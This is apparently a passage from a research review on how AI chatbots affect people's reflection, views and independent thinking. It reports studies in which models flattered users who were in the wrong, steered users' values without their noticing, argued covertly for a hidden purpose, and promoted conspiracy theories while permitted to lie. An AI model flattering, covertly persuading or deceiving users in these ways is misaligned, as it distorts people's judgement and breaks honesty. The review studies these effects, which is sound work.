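Two other findings from this experiment are only correlations. People who described AI in warmer terms were more likely to make oracle requests, and people who made oracle requests shifted further on their decision than those who didn't. The people who made these requests may have been less settled to begin with.

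A separate three-week study offers better evidence that an AI's behaviour affects how people use it. Its researchers randomly assigned 1,015 people to a sycophantic AI that affirmed them, a challenging one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues classified the 95,405 messages these people sent. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. This result is also causal, though the sycophantic and challenging AIs each received only about one more oracle request per hundred messages than the balanced one.

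The challenging AI increased oracle use as much as the flattering one did, so flattery cannot be the whole explanation. Both AIs took a position on whatever the person said, and people may ask for more verdicts from a partner that keeps giving them. This complicates the suggestion, which came out of the career trial, that a chatbot should disagree more often. Arguments against the nurse's plan might help her test it, or they might teach her to come back for a ruling. (Whether such an AI also shifts her judgement is a question for the next section.)

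In all of these studies, Cheng and colleagues counted what people asked for. They did not measure harm or check whether people acted on the answers or got worse at reflecting without the AI.

### "Disempowering" conversations

In a larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those in which handing over judgement might go wrong. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. The nurse would be disempowered if a chatbot convinced her, wrongly, that no clinic would keep her for more than a year, if it talked her into caring about job titles that she doesn't value, or if she sent a resignation letter it had written that misstated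 her reasons.

This definition concerns authorship more than reflective capacity. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill is not always disempowering. For example, people who can no longer navigate by the stars have GPS. The loss is disempowering only if people need the skill to see their situation accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Reflection seems to be such a skill, but a single conversation can't show whether someone is losing it.

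A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. On the value-judgement scale, asking the AI whether you are a good person is an example of moderate potential, and telling it that you trust only its ethical guidance is an example of severe potential. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, though this is a lenient test because there are only four levels.

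Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which employs two of the paper's four authors, reports in its summary that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations on each scale. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

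These rates are much lower than the 13% of donated messages that Cheng and colleagues classed as oracle use, but the two studies counted different things. Cheng and colleagues would count a single "Should I take the clinic job?", whereas Sharma and colleagues would probably rate it mild at most, because they were looking for extensive deference within one conversation. They also could not follow people from one conversation to the next, so if the nurse asked one such question every evening for a month, they could rate all thirty conversations as mild and miss the habit.

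In the worst conversations about relationships, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and they accepted its judgement without reasoning about it themselves. In others, users asked Claude dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages, which they sent almost unchanged. Users usually asked outright for these judgements and messages, and rarely pushed back.

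Some people who sent messages that Claude drafted regretted it afterwards, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations that someone had acted against their own values, and in 0.048% that someone had adopted a false belief. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

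Claude users can give a thumbs up or thumbs down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average on all three scales. Approval fell below average when there were signs that someone's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. Low ratings are to be expected in these cases, because the researchers often identified them by looking for regret. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

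These ratings come from people who chose to give feedback, and each applies to a whole conversation. The ratings don't show that people liked the disempowering part, or that they would have disliked a reply that left the judgement to them. In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but people may have sent less feedback about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, leaving a larger share about personal conversations.

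### What does the AI replace?

If the nurse couldn't ask a chatbot whether to leave her job, she might think it over alone, ask a friend, pay a professional or do nothing. Anthropic acknowledges in its study of personal guidance that transcripts can't show whom people would have asked instead, but they do contain hints. In the study, 22% of people mentioned also seeking support elsewhere, such as from family, friends, professionals or websites, and some told Claude they were using AI because they could not get or afford a professional.

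When Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 donors why they took personal questions to AI, 81% said it was available when they needed it, 65% that it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% that it felt less judgemental. Many of them apparently used AI at least sometimes instead of asking another person. Their answers don't show how often they used it instead of thinking alone.

The best way to find out is to take the AI away, as Zhao and colleagues did with 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

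Compared with the one-day group, those who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and had more contact with people in person. They spent no more time working. In written comments at the end, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, but 8% said they had turned to people for things they would normally have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

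These effects are small, and the two groups dropped out at different rates, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey compared with 74% of the one-day group. About a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI at least once when they weren't supposed to. Still, the experiment gives some causal evidence that everyday AI use replaces contact with other people.

It provides much less evidence about reflection. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and nobody measured how much or how well they reflected, or whom they talked to about personal decisions. The nurse might lose something indirectly if a call to her sister about a recipe would have turned into a conversation about work. To test this, researchers could have asked everyone at the start to name a personal decision they had yet to make, then asked each day whether they had thought about it and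 with whom.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had given up AI for longer reported feeling more competent and more autonomous than the others, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Perhaps they had found that they could manage more of their own thinking than they expected. But neither difference was significant at the end of the two weeks without AI, and both appeared only after people were free to use it again. People may also have felt more competent and autonomous because they were proud of completing the two weeks.

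## Does talking with an AI shift people's views and values without their noticing?

A chatbot's replies can change the conclusion someone reaches, even if they asked only for help thinking. Suppose the nurse from the earlier example asks what she should consider before answering the clinic. The chatbot might agree with what she already seems to think. It might ask three questions about her tiredness and none about her patients, so that she spends the evening thinking about reasons to leave. If it lists things to consider, it will probably include some she wouldn't have thought of and omit others that matter to her. Models also pick up leanings in training, perhaps towards treating a career as something to advance, and these could affect the replies even if nobody intended them to.

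Some of this influence is easier to assess than the rest. If the chatbot argues that the clinic would give her more predictable hours, she can check the argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them. Selective questions don't fit either description well, because nobody has deceived the nurse, yet she can't inspect questions the chatbot never asked.

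Influence can also be hidden when a person can read every argument the chatbot makes. A company might conceal that it has instructed its chatbot to favour one side. Or the nurse might know exactly what the chatbot is doing and still not realise that it has changed her mind. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) describes explicitly biased chatbots that often tried to persuade people by reframing the topic, which is harder to spot than a bad argument.

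Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, describe earlier experiments in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The writers' own attitudes moved towards that side, most did not notice, and warnings did not help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that preparing people beforehand can help, so it is unclear how much protection a warning gives.

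### A shift in values that soon faded

In their own experiment, Rahman and colleagues instructed the chatbots not to push people in any direction. They measured people's values with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 values in a circle so that neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. The 19 values form four larger groups, which the nurse's decision can illustrate.

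| Group | What it covers | What the nurse might weigh | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | Trying a different kind of nursing | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | A more senior post | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Keeping a pension she can rely on | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Care for other people and the wider world | Not leaving the ward short of staff | Social |

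Schwartz's questionnaire describes people who hold each value, and respondents rate how much each description resembles them, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted the average rating for ten social descriptions from the average for seven personal ones. Someone who averaged 4.2 on the personal descriptions and 4.6 on the social ones would score −0.4, which means they gave somewhat more weight to social concerns. Participants started at about −0.4.

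The researchers recruited 200 American adults, who each gave written advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit that set personal concerns against social ones. In one, someone was offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived. In another, a 23-year-old who paid half the household's rent and cared for a younger sibling had signed a tenancy agreement for a home two hours away. After giving advice on each dilemma, participants completed a different 19-item version of the values questionnaire.

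Everyone handled the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before advising on the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots were told to help people reason without recommending anything, and their instructions named no values. Every conversation began with the same scripted question about what was worth weighing, to keep people from revealing an opinion the chatbot could agree with. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated considerations already in the dilemma, and they could not reply to it.

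People who talked with a chatbot moved towards personal focus. Compared with the readers, the shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). A person would move by 0.43 points if they rated three of the seven personal descriptions one point higher and changed nothing else. Most of the shift came from people giving more weight to self-enhancement values, such as achievement, while their ratings of caring for others hardly fell.

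By the end of the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes, the differences between the chatbot users and the readers had almost disappeared (between −0.06 and 0.08 points). The chatbot users' scores had fallen, and the readers' scores had also moved slightly towards personal focus.

Participants also don't seem to have been able to detect the shift from how much they liked the chatbot, because their ratings of its quality, intelligence and trustworthiness did not significantly predict who had shifted. But nobody asked them whether they had noticed a change in their priorities. They had little reason to look for one, since they learned only afterwards that the study was about changes in values.

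Rahman and colleagues suspect that the chatbots passed on their own leanings. Earlier audits found that commercial models' answers tend to reflect values common in rich Western countries, where people put relatively more weight on autonomy and achievement. This would explain why three companies' models moved people in the same direction. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the chatbots' replies discussed personal considerations more than social ones.

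The shift might simply have come from thinking harder about the second dilemma. The chatbot users spent nearly four minutes longer on it than the readers did, and they had to write messages about it. Unlike the fixed text, the chatbots could also bring up new considerations. A matched written exercise would show whether people shift this way whenever they think harder about such a dilemma.

It's also unclear whether the shift affected anyone's advice. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversation, but the researchers did not score whether the advice favoured the personal or the social option. People given the same chatbot did not write noticeably more similar advice. The dilemmas also all belonged to strangers, whereas the nurse has thought about her own job for years, which might make her priorities harder to change. But she might also talk to the chatbot for much longer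 than ten minutes.

A change that fades within minutes could still matter if she accepts the clinic's offer right after the conversation. If she waits until the next day, this effect will probably be gone.

### Taking someone's side in a conflict

Agreement is a more obvious influence, but people may mistake it for an independent opinion. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that across 11 AI models, now mostly out of date, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

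They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either defended their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed the reply came from an AI or a person.

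In the 2025 preprint's third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. Half of them talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to a version instructed to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

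Participants then rated how right their behaviour had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing something about themselves. The table shows the differences between the two groups on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | More "in the right" after agreement | Less willing to repair after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
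| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points | 1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | 1.53 points | 1.03 points |
| Own past conflict, live conversation | 800 | 1.04 points | 0.49 points |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had opinions about them, but a shift of a full point on a seven-point scale is still large for one conversation. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had met with disagreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with agreement.

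The results don't show how much of this gap came from agreement, because no group received a neutral reply. Such a reply would have been hard to create, since the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Flattery may have made people surer of themselves, criticism may have made them less sure, or both. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives some reason to think criticism played a large part. It found that AI conversations about topics such as housing and immigration made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but it found no sign that an AI told to strengthen those views did so. People may respond differently, though, when the question is whether they behaved badly.

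The critical AI in the third experiment also condemned people regardless of what they had done. Some of them may have been right to exclude someone from a party, so losing confidence would be a mistake for them. The live conversations therefore show that people's judgement of themselves shifted with the AI's verdict, but not which verdict was more accurate. The imagined disputes give clearer evidence about accuracy, because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong.

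People preferred the AI that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and in the live conversations were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues think this is partly because people like to see themselves as generous and moral, and an agreeable AI supports that view without requiring them to change. But many participants described it as fair, honest or objective. According to the preprint, they used such words about as often for the critical AI, so they apparently couldn't tell from the conversation that either AI's verdict was set in advance.

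This makes the influence partly hidden, even though the agreement is easy to see. Suppose the nurse has quarrelled with a colleague who refused to swap shifts, and a chatbot tells her she was right to be angry. She can't see that it would have sided with the colleague if the colleague had asked first. Knowing that an AI wrote the reply would probably not make it influence her less. In the second experiment, participants trusted replies less when they were labelled as from an AI rather than a person, but the replies influenced them just as much.

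The agreeable replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so the nurse might feel she had thought the quarrel through when she had mostly thought about her own side.

Praise is different from agreement, so these experiments need not conflict with the career study described earlier, in which the amount of praise people received had no clear connection with how they fared. "Great, thanks for sharing that" is praise, and gives the nurse no reason to believe anything in particular. "You were right to be angry" endorses a claim she may have doubted, and that claim affects whether she apologises. A chatbot can agree with her in a flat tone or disagree warmly. In the first of the three experiments, the position the AI took made a large difference to people's judgements, while a warmer tone made no significant difference.

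The career participants were also making plans rather than defending themselves in a dispute, and all of them received some praise. The *Science* experiments instead compared an AI that always took people's side with one that always opposed them. Flattery from an AI could therefore be harmless when people plan their careers but still mislead them about their disputes.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

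Many people worry that AI could change their views through small nudges over months of ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing its purpose. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

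| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a two-way policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times as much effect as two months of hidden arguments, though some of its effect would probably fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect in the newer experiment faded at the same rate, the open conversation would still have shifted opinions by eight or nine points after a month, far more than the hidden arguments did.

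Velez and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a long argument about politics. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's strong performance in persuasion experiments has not carried over to the outside world.

For personal reflection, the result is partly reassuring. Eight weeks of hidden arguments changed opinions very little, which is good evidence against the idea that any biased chatbot will slowly reshape its users' views.

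But the stealthy chatbot may have had few chances to argue, because economic policy presumably comes up only now and then when people are asking for recipes or help with spreadsheets. The nurse's reflective conversations are different because she brings up her job every evening. She gives the topic the same sustained attention as people did in the open conversation, but any leaning in the chatbot's replies could be as well hidden as the stealthy chatbot's purpose. The experiment did not test this combination. The stealthy chatbot also always argued against people's existing views, so its weak effect doesn't show what happens when a chatbot keeps agreeing with someone for eight weeks.

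People can also get information about economic policy from newspapers, friends and politicians, any of which may counteract what a chatbot tells them. Far fewer people could tell the nurse that she doesn't resent her colleagues. But she can compare the chatbot's suggestions with years of her own experience, while most people have little direct experience of economic policy.

Evidence is mixed on whether an AI's unintended leanings change people's views. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for a side changed people's views, but when models simply discussed a topic, their own political leanings had no detectable effect. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people's opinions shifted after they spoke aloud with an AI, even when it had no instruction to favour a side. The shift was larger among people who had initially disagreed with the AI. People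 may respond differently to speech, which could explain the different results, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

### When a changed mind is an improvement

People often reflect because they suspect they are wrong, so an AI that never changed anyone's mind would not be much use. In the imagined disputes, people who were told they were in the wrong were more willing to apologise, and most readers of the original stories would probably have approved. The critical replies were also more likely to mention the other person's point of view, as a good friend might.

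Talking with an AI can also correct mistaken beliefs about facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested why these conversations reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was much weaker when researchers instructed the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Other changes, such as halving the length of its replies, made no clear difference. Belief still fell by about nine points (0.46 standard deviations) when researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, which meant they could judge its evidence with that purpose in mind.

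The same abilities can mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, and came away trusting AI more.

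People's feelings about the conversation were again a poor guide to whether it had helped them. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later correction reversed the damage.

These safeguards would help with the factual parts of the nurse's decision. If a chatbot has misled her about the clinic's pension, the right figure can correct the mistake. But an instruction to be accurate helps much less with the question of whether she has outgrown nursing, because a chatbot can support either answer using only true statements about her life. It can mention the four bad weeks in March or the good ones in April, and she would have to notice which weeks it left out.

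An AI's opinion can also be useful to someone who doesn't adopt it. In their study of oracle use, Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people's feelings about how a coin lands reflect what they already preferred. They also describe a study in which an AI system made guesses about its users, and the users found that this helped them reflect whether or not the guesses were accurate. If the chatbot tells the nurse to take the clinic job and she feels disappointed, she has learned something about what she wants. This works best when the chatbot's answer is clear enough that she can react against it. She is less likely to react that way to a month of questions that all happen to be about how tired she is.

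## Do people think less for themselves during and after AI use?

An AI that never changes the nurse's mind could still affect how much thinking she does. If she asks a chatbot every evening why her day went badly, she may think less about it while she has the chatbot's answer. She may also get worse at working it out alone, and not notice until she has to. Researchers can study the first possibility by watching people use an AI, but to study the second they need to test people without one. Nearly all of this research uses schoolwork, puzzles or jobs, so it is unclear how much of it applies to self-reflection.

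### Why people hand over their thinking

In *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert proposed that people decide whether to offload by judging their own abilities and the tools around them. For example, someone who needs to remember a phone number weighs the effort of writing it down against how sure they are of remembering it. *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* cites studies in which people offloaded less when they thought an aid was unreliable or would not help much.

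These judgements are often wrong. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* describes an experiment by Gilbert in which people dragged circles around a screen and had to remember to treat a few of them differently. Those who remembered fewer circles unaided later set more reminders, but so did less confident people, regardless of how good their memory was. In a second experiment, people who were less confident on an unrelated visual task also set more reminders. According to *Get the unbalance right*, people also tend to offload more than they need to, and to offload more if an earlier part of the task allowed it.

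*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which people who offload work do better straight away but remember less of what they handed over and become less skilled at it. Some of the best-known evidence for this is shaky. A 2011 study reported that people remember facts less well when they expect to be able to look them up, but parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate. Another study found that habitual GPS users' spatial memory declined faster over three years, but it did not randomly assign anyone to use GPS.

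What people lose by using AI matters only if they wanted to keep it. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* points out that an AI can outline a dense article and leave the reader more attention for comparing the article's claims and checking its assumptions. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) draws on an older distinction, from research on how pupils seek help, between asking for just enough help to carry on and asking for the solution. The same chatbot will usually provide either, so whether it builds a person's skill or does the task for them depends partly on what they ask for.

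People can also stop checking the AI's answers altogether. Ul Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, reports that Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", to distinguish it from handing over one task while continuing to reason. The nurse would surrender her judgement if she asked a chatbot what her diary entries about her manager mean and accepted its answer, but she would offload only the search if she had it find those entries and then read them herself.

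### Fewer people admit that they don't know

Access to an AI can make people much less likely to admit they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some people could also see an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

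**Share of questions people declined to answer**

| Experiment | People | Paid for accuracy? | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| Stored AI answers, on request | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Same, with reminders about payment | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
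| AI answers appear automatically | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When there was no reward for accuracy, people with the AI got about 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some people to drop correct answers. People with the AI also rated their confidence much higher, at an average of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

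In the paid versions, people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. With these incentives, they consulted the AI less often and got more answers right. In the last two experiments, they also chose not to answer more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI made people less willing, but not less able, to withhold an answer.

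Someone who usually gets correct facts from chatbots could reasonably have trusted this one, and nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right. The researchers also counted blank boxes and random typing as declining to answer, so part of the drop may come from bored participants copying what was on the screen when they would otherwise have left the box empty.

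People also seem to think less critically when they have more confidence in an AI, according to Margondai and colleagues' account of a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025). Lee and colleagues asked 319 office and professional workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. Ul Alam adds that the workers' effort shifted from solving problems towards checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work. But the workers were describing their thinking from memory, and they may have trusted the AI most with easy tasks that needed little thought.

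### A small study of essay writing

The best-known study of AI and thinking is much weaker than its publicity suggests. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays over three sessions, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity (how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked) and felt the least ownership of their essays. In the first session, 83% of them could not accurately quote from what they had just written.

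Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users still showed reduced brain connectivity, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as a lingering harm. But both groups were small, and they were writing on topics they had already written about.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, list other problems. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. The original paper also reports opposite quoting results for the fourth session in two places. Weaker connectivity might mean only that people were less motivated or paying attention to different things. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those who had no tools, which does not fit the idea that all outside help adds to a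 mental debt.

It's also unsurprising that people can't quote sentences that ChatGPT wrote. They may never have learned the sentences, which is different from having a worse memory. They may also have been right to feel little ownership of the text.

### What happens when the AI is gone?

The strongest evidence of a loss comes from the three randomised experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which involved 1,222 people. In two experiments, people worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone. The third experiment used the same procedure for reading comprehension.

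**Average scores on the unaided test**

| Experiment | Earlier work with AI | Earlier work without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the gap. The researchers removed people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers, so more weak students may have stayed in the AI group. The second experiment screened everyone with a test before the AI appeared, and its gap was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first.

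People who had used the AI also gave up more often. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the unaided problems, compared with 11% for the others, and in the reading experiment they skipped 8%, compared with 1%. In the second experiment the difference was small and not statistically significant. In that experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. These two groups of AI users had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways.

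A trial that Riva and colleagues review found a similar loss among 52 software developers learning a new programming library. Those who had AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. But in another trial, with 117 university students, ChatGPT improved the students' essays and made no significant difference to how much they learned.

Maier and colleagues also found no clear loss, although they too used fraction problems. People who had practised with an AI got 62% of the unaided questions right, compared with 65% for those who had practised alone. Their assistant gave guidance unless someone explicitly asked for a full answer, which fewer than 40% of people ever did. This could explain why their result differs from those of the earlier experiments. But the estimate is imprecise, so a moderate loss remains possible.

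The same experiment provides some evidence that the harm comes from the AI giving people full answers. Between problems, the researchers showed some randomly chosen people how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their learning. This roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of getting each unaided question right by about 50%, though the improvement on the unaided questions was barely statistically significant. The messages also encouraged people to think about how well they understood the method, which might have helped even if they had asked for just as many answers.

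Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve puzzles by using logical clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes, some could give up a fraction of a point to have an AI tell them where one object went. On the unaided puzzles afterwards, all the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered hints for the smallest point deduction took longer than those with no AI (112 seconds per puzzle against 92). People improved more if they had spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for a hint. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of hints was not related to improvement. This finding is correlational, but it suggests that people can ask for help often and still learn if they try first.

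These unaided tests came soon after people had used the AI, and evidence about longer periods is weaker. Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, with the strongest association among the youngest. But the study relied on self-reports from a single point in time, and people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that students who hand work over to AI could lose skills and then hand over more, but its survey didn't follow anyone for long enough to observe this cycle.

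Ul Alam describes records of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve and did worse on those topics in later supervised tests. This is consistent with a lasting loss, although much else in education changed in that time.

### Doctors who went back to working alone

Colonoscopy is a rare case where researchers can check whether experts lose a skill after using AI, because doctors do some examinations with AI and some without it. The AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. In a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, they detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards.

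The study was not randomized, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. Margondai and colleagues also note that the doctors did not find significantly fewer growths per examination or significantly fewer advanced growths, though a loss of skill would be expected to reduce both. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

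A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill after a period with AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they were no better or worse afterwards than before.

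The trials used different measures, so they can only be compared roughly. In the Polish data, the odds of finding a growth fell by about 27%. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This is evidence against a loss as big as the Polish one, but a smaller loss is still possible. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors' performance while they were using it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

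Training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had learned with AI later performed better on their own, though the study included only six doctors.

### Calculators, writing and earlier worries

People have worried about offloading mental work since at least ancient Greece. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects that writing will make people forgetful because they will rely on it instead of their memories. People probably memorise fewer speeches now than they did then. But writing also lets them keep a thought in front of them long enough to examine it, which is why a diary is useful for self-reflection.

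The evidence on calculators is more systematic. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving skills. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The calculator studies are better evidence against a general decline, because in the studies of older adults, people whose minds were already failing may have stopped using computers.

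These findings make it hard to argue that handing mental work to a tool is harmful in itself. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to add or divide, and a teacher usually decides when calculators can be used. A chatbot can make those decisions as well. Margondai and colleagues identify this as the main reason AI might differ from older tools, which stored information or calculated while people did the composing. They call it a hypothesis with limited support, which seems right. The fractions experiments fit it, but they mostly show what happens when people can get complete answers with almost no effort.

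### Does any of this apply to self-reflection?

The argument that AI weakens a skill by taking away practice is less convincing for self-reflection than for fractions. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people who never asked for a hint improved from 2.0 to 3.9 correctly placed objects a minute in about an hour, but they saw the right answer after every puzzle. When the nurse concludes that she has outgrown nursing, she gets no such feedback. She could reflect every night for years without getting better at it. In the research described earlier, students who kept diaries reported no more insight than those who didn't. If she has been learning little from the practice, she has less to lose by letting an AI do it for her.

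Some parts of self-reflection have answers that a person can check. The nurse can predict how she will feel after a month of day shifts, work the shifts, and see whether she was right. If a chatbot always makes the prediction for her, she loses a chance to find out how well she knows herself, much as a pupil loses a chance to find out whether they can divide fractions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* offers a similar explanation for why people gave up sooner, which is that people who never work alone don't discover what they are capable of.

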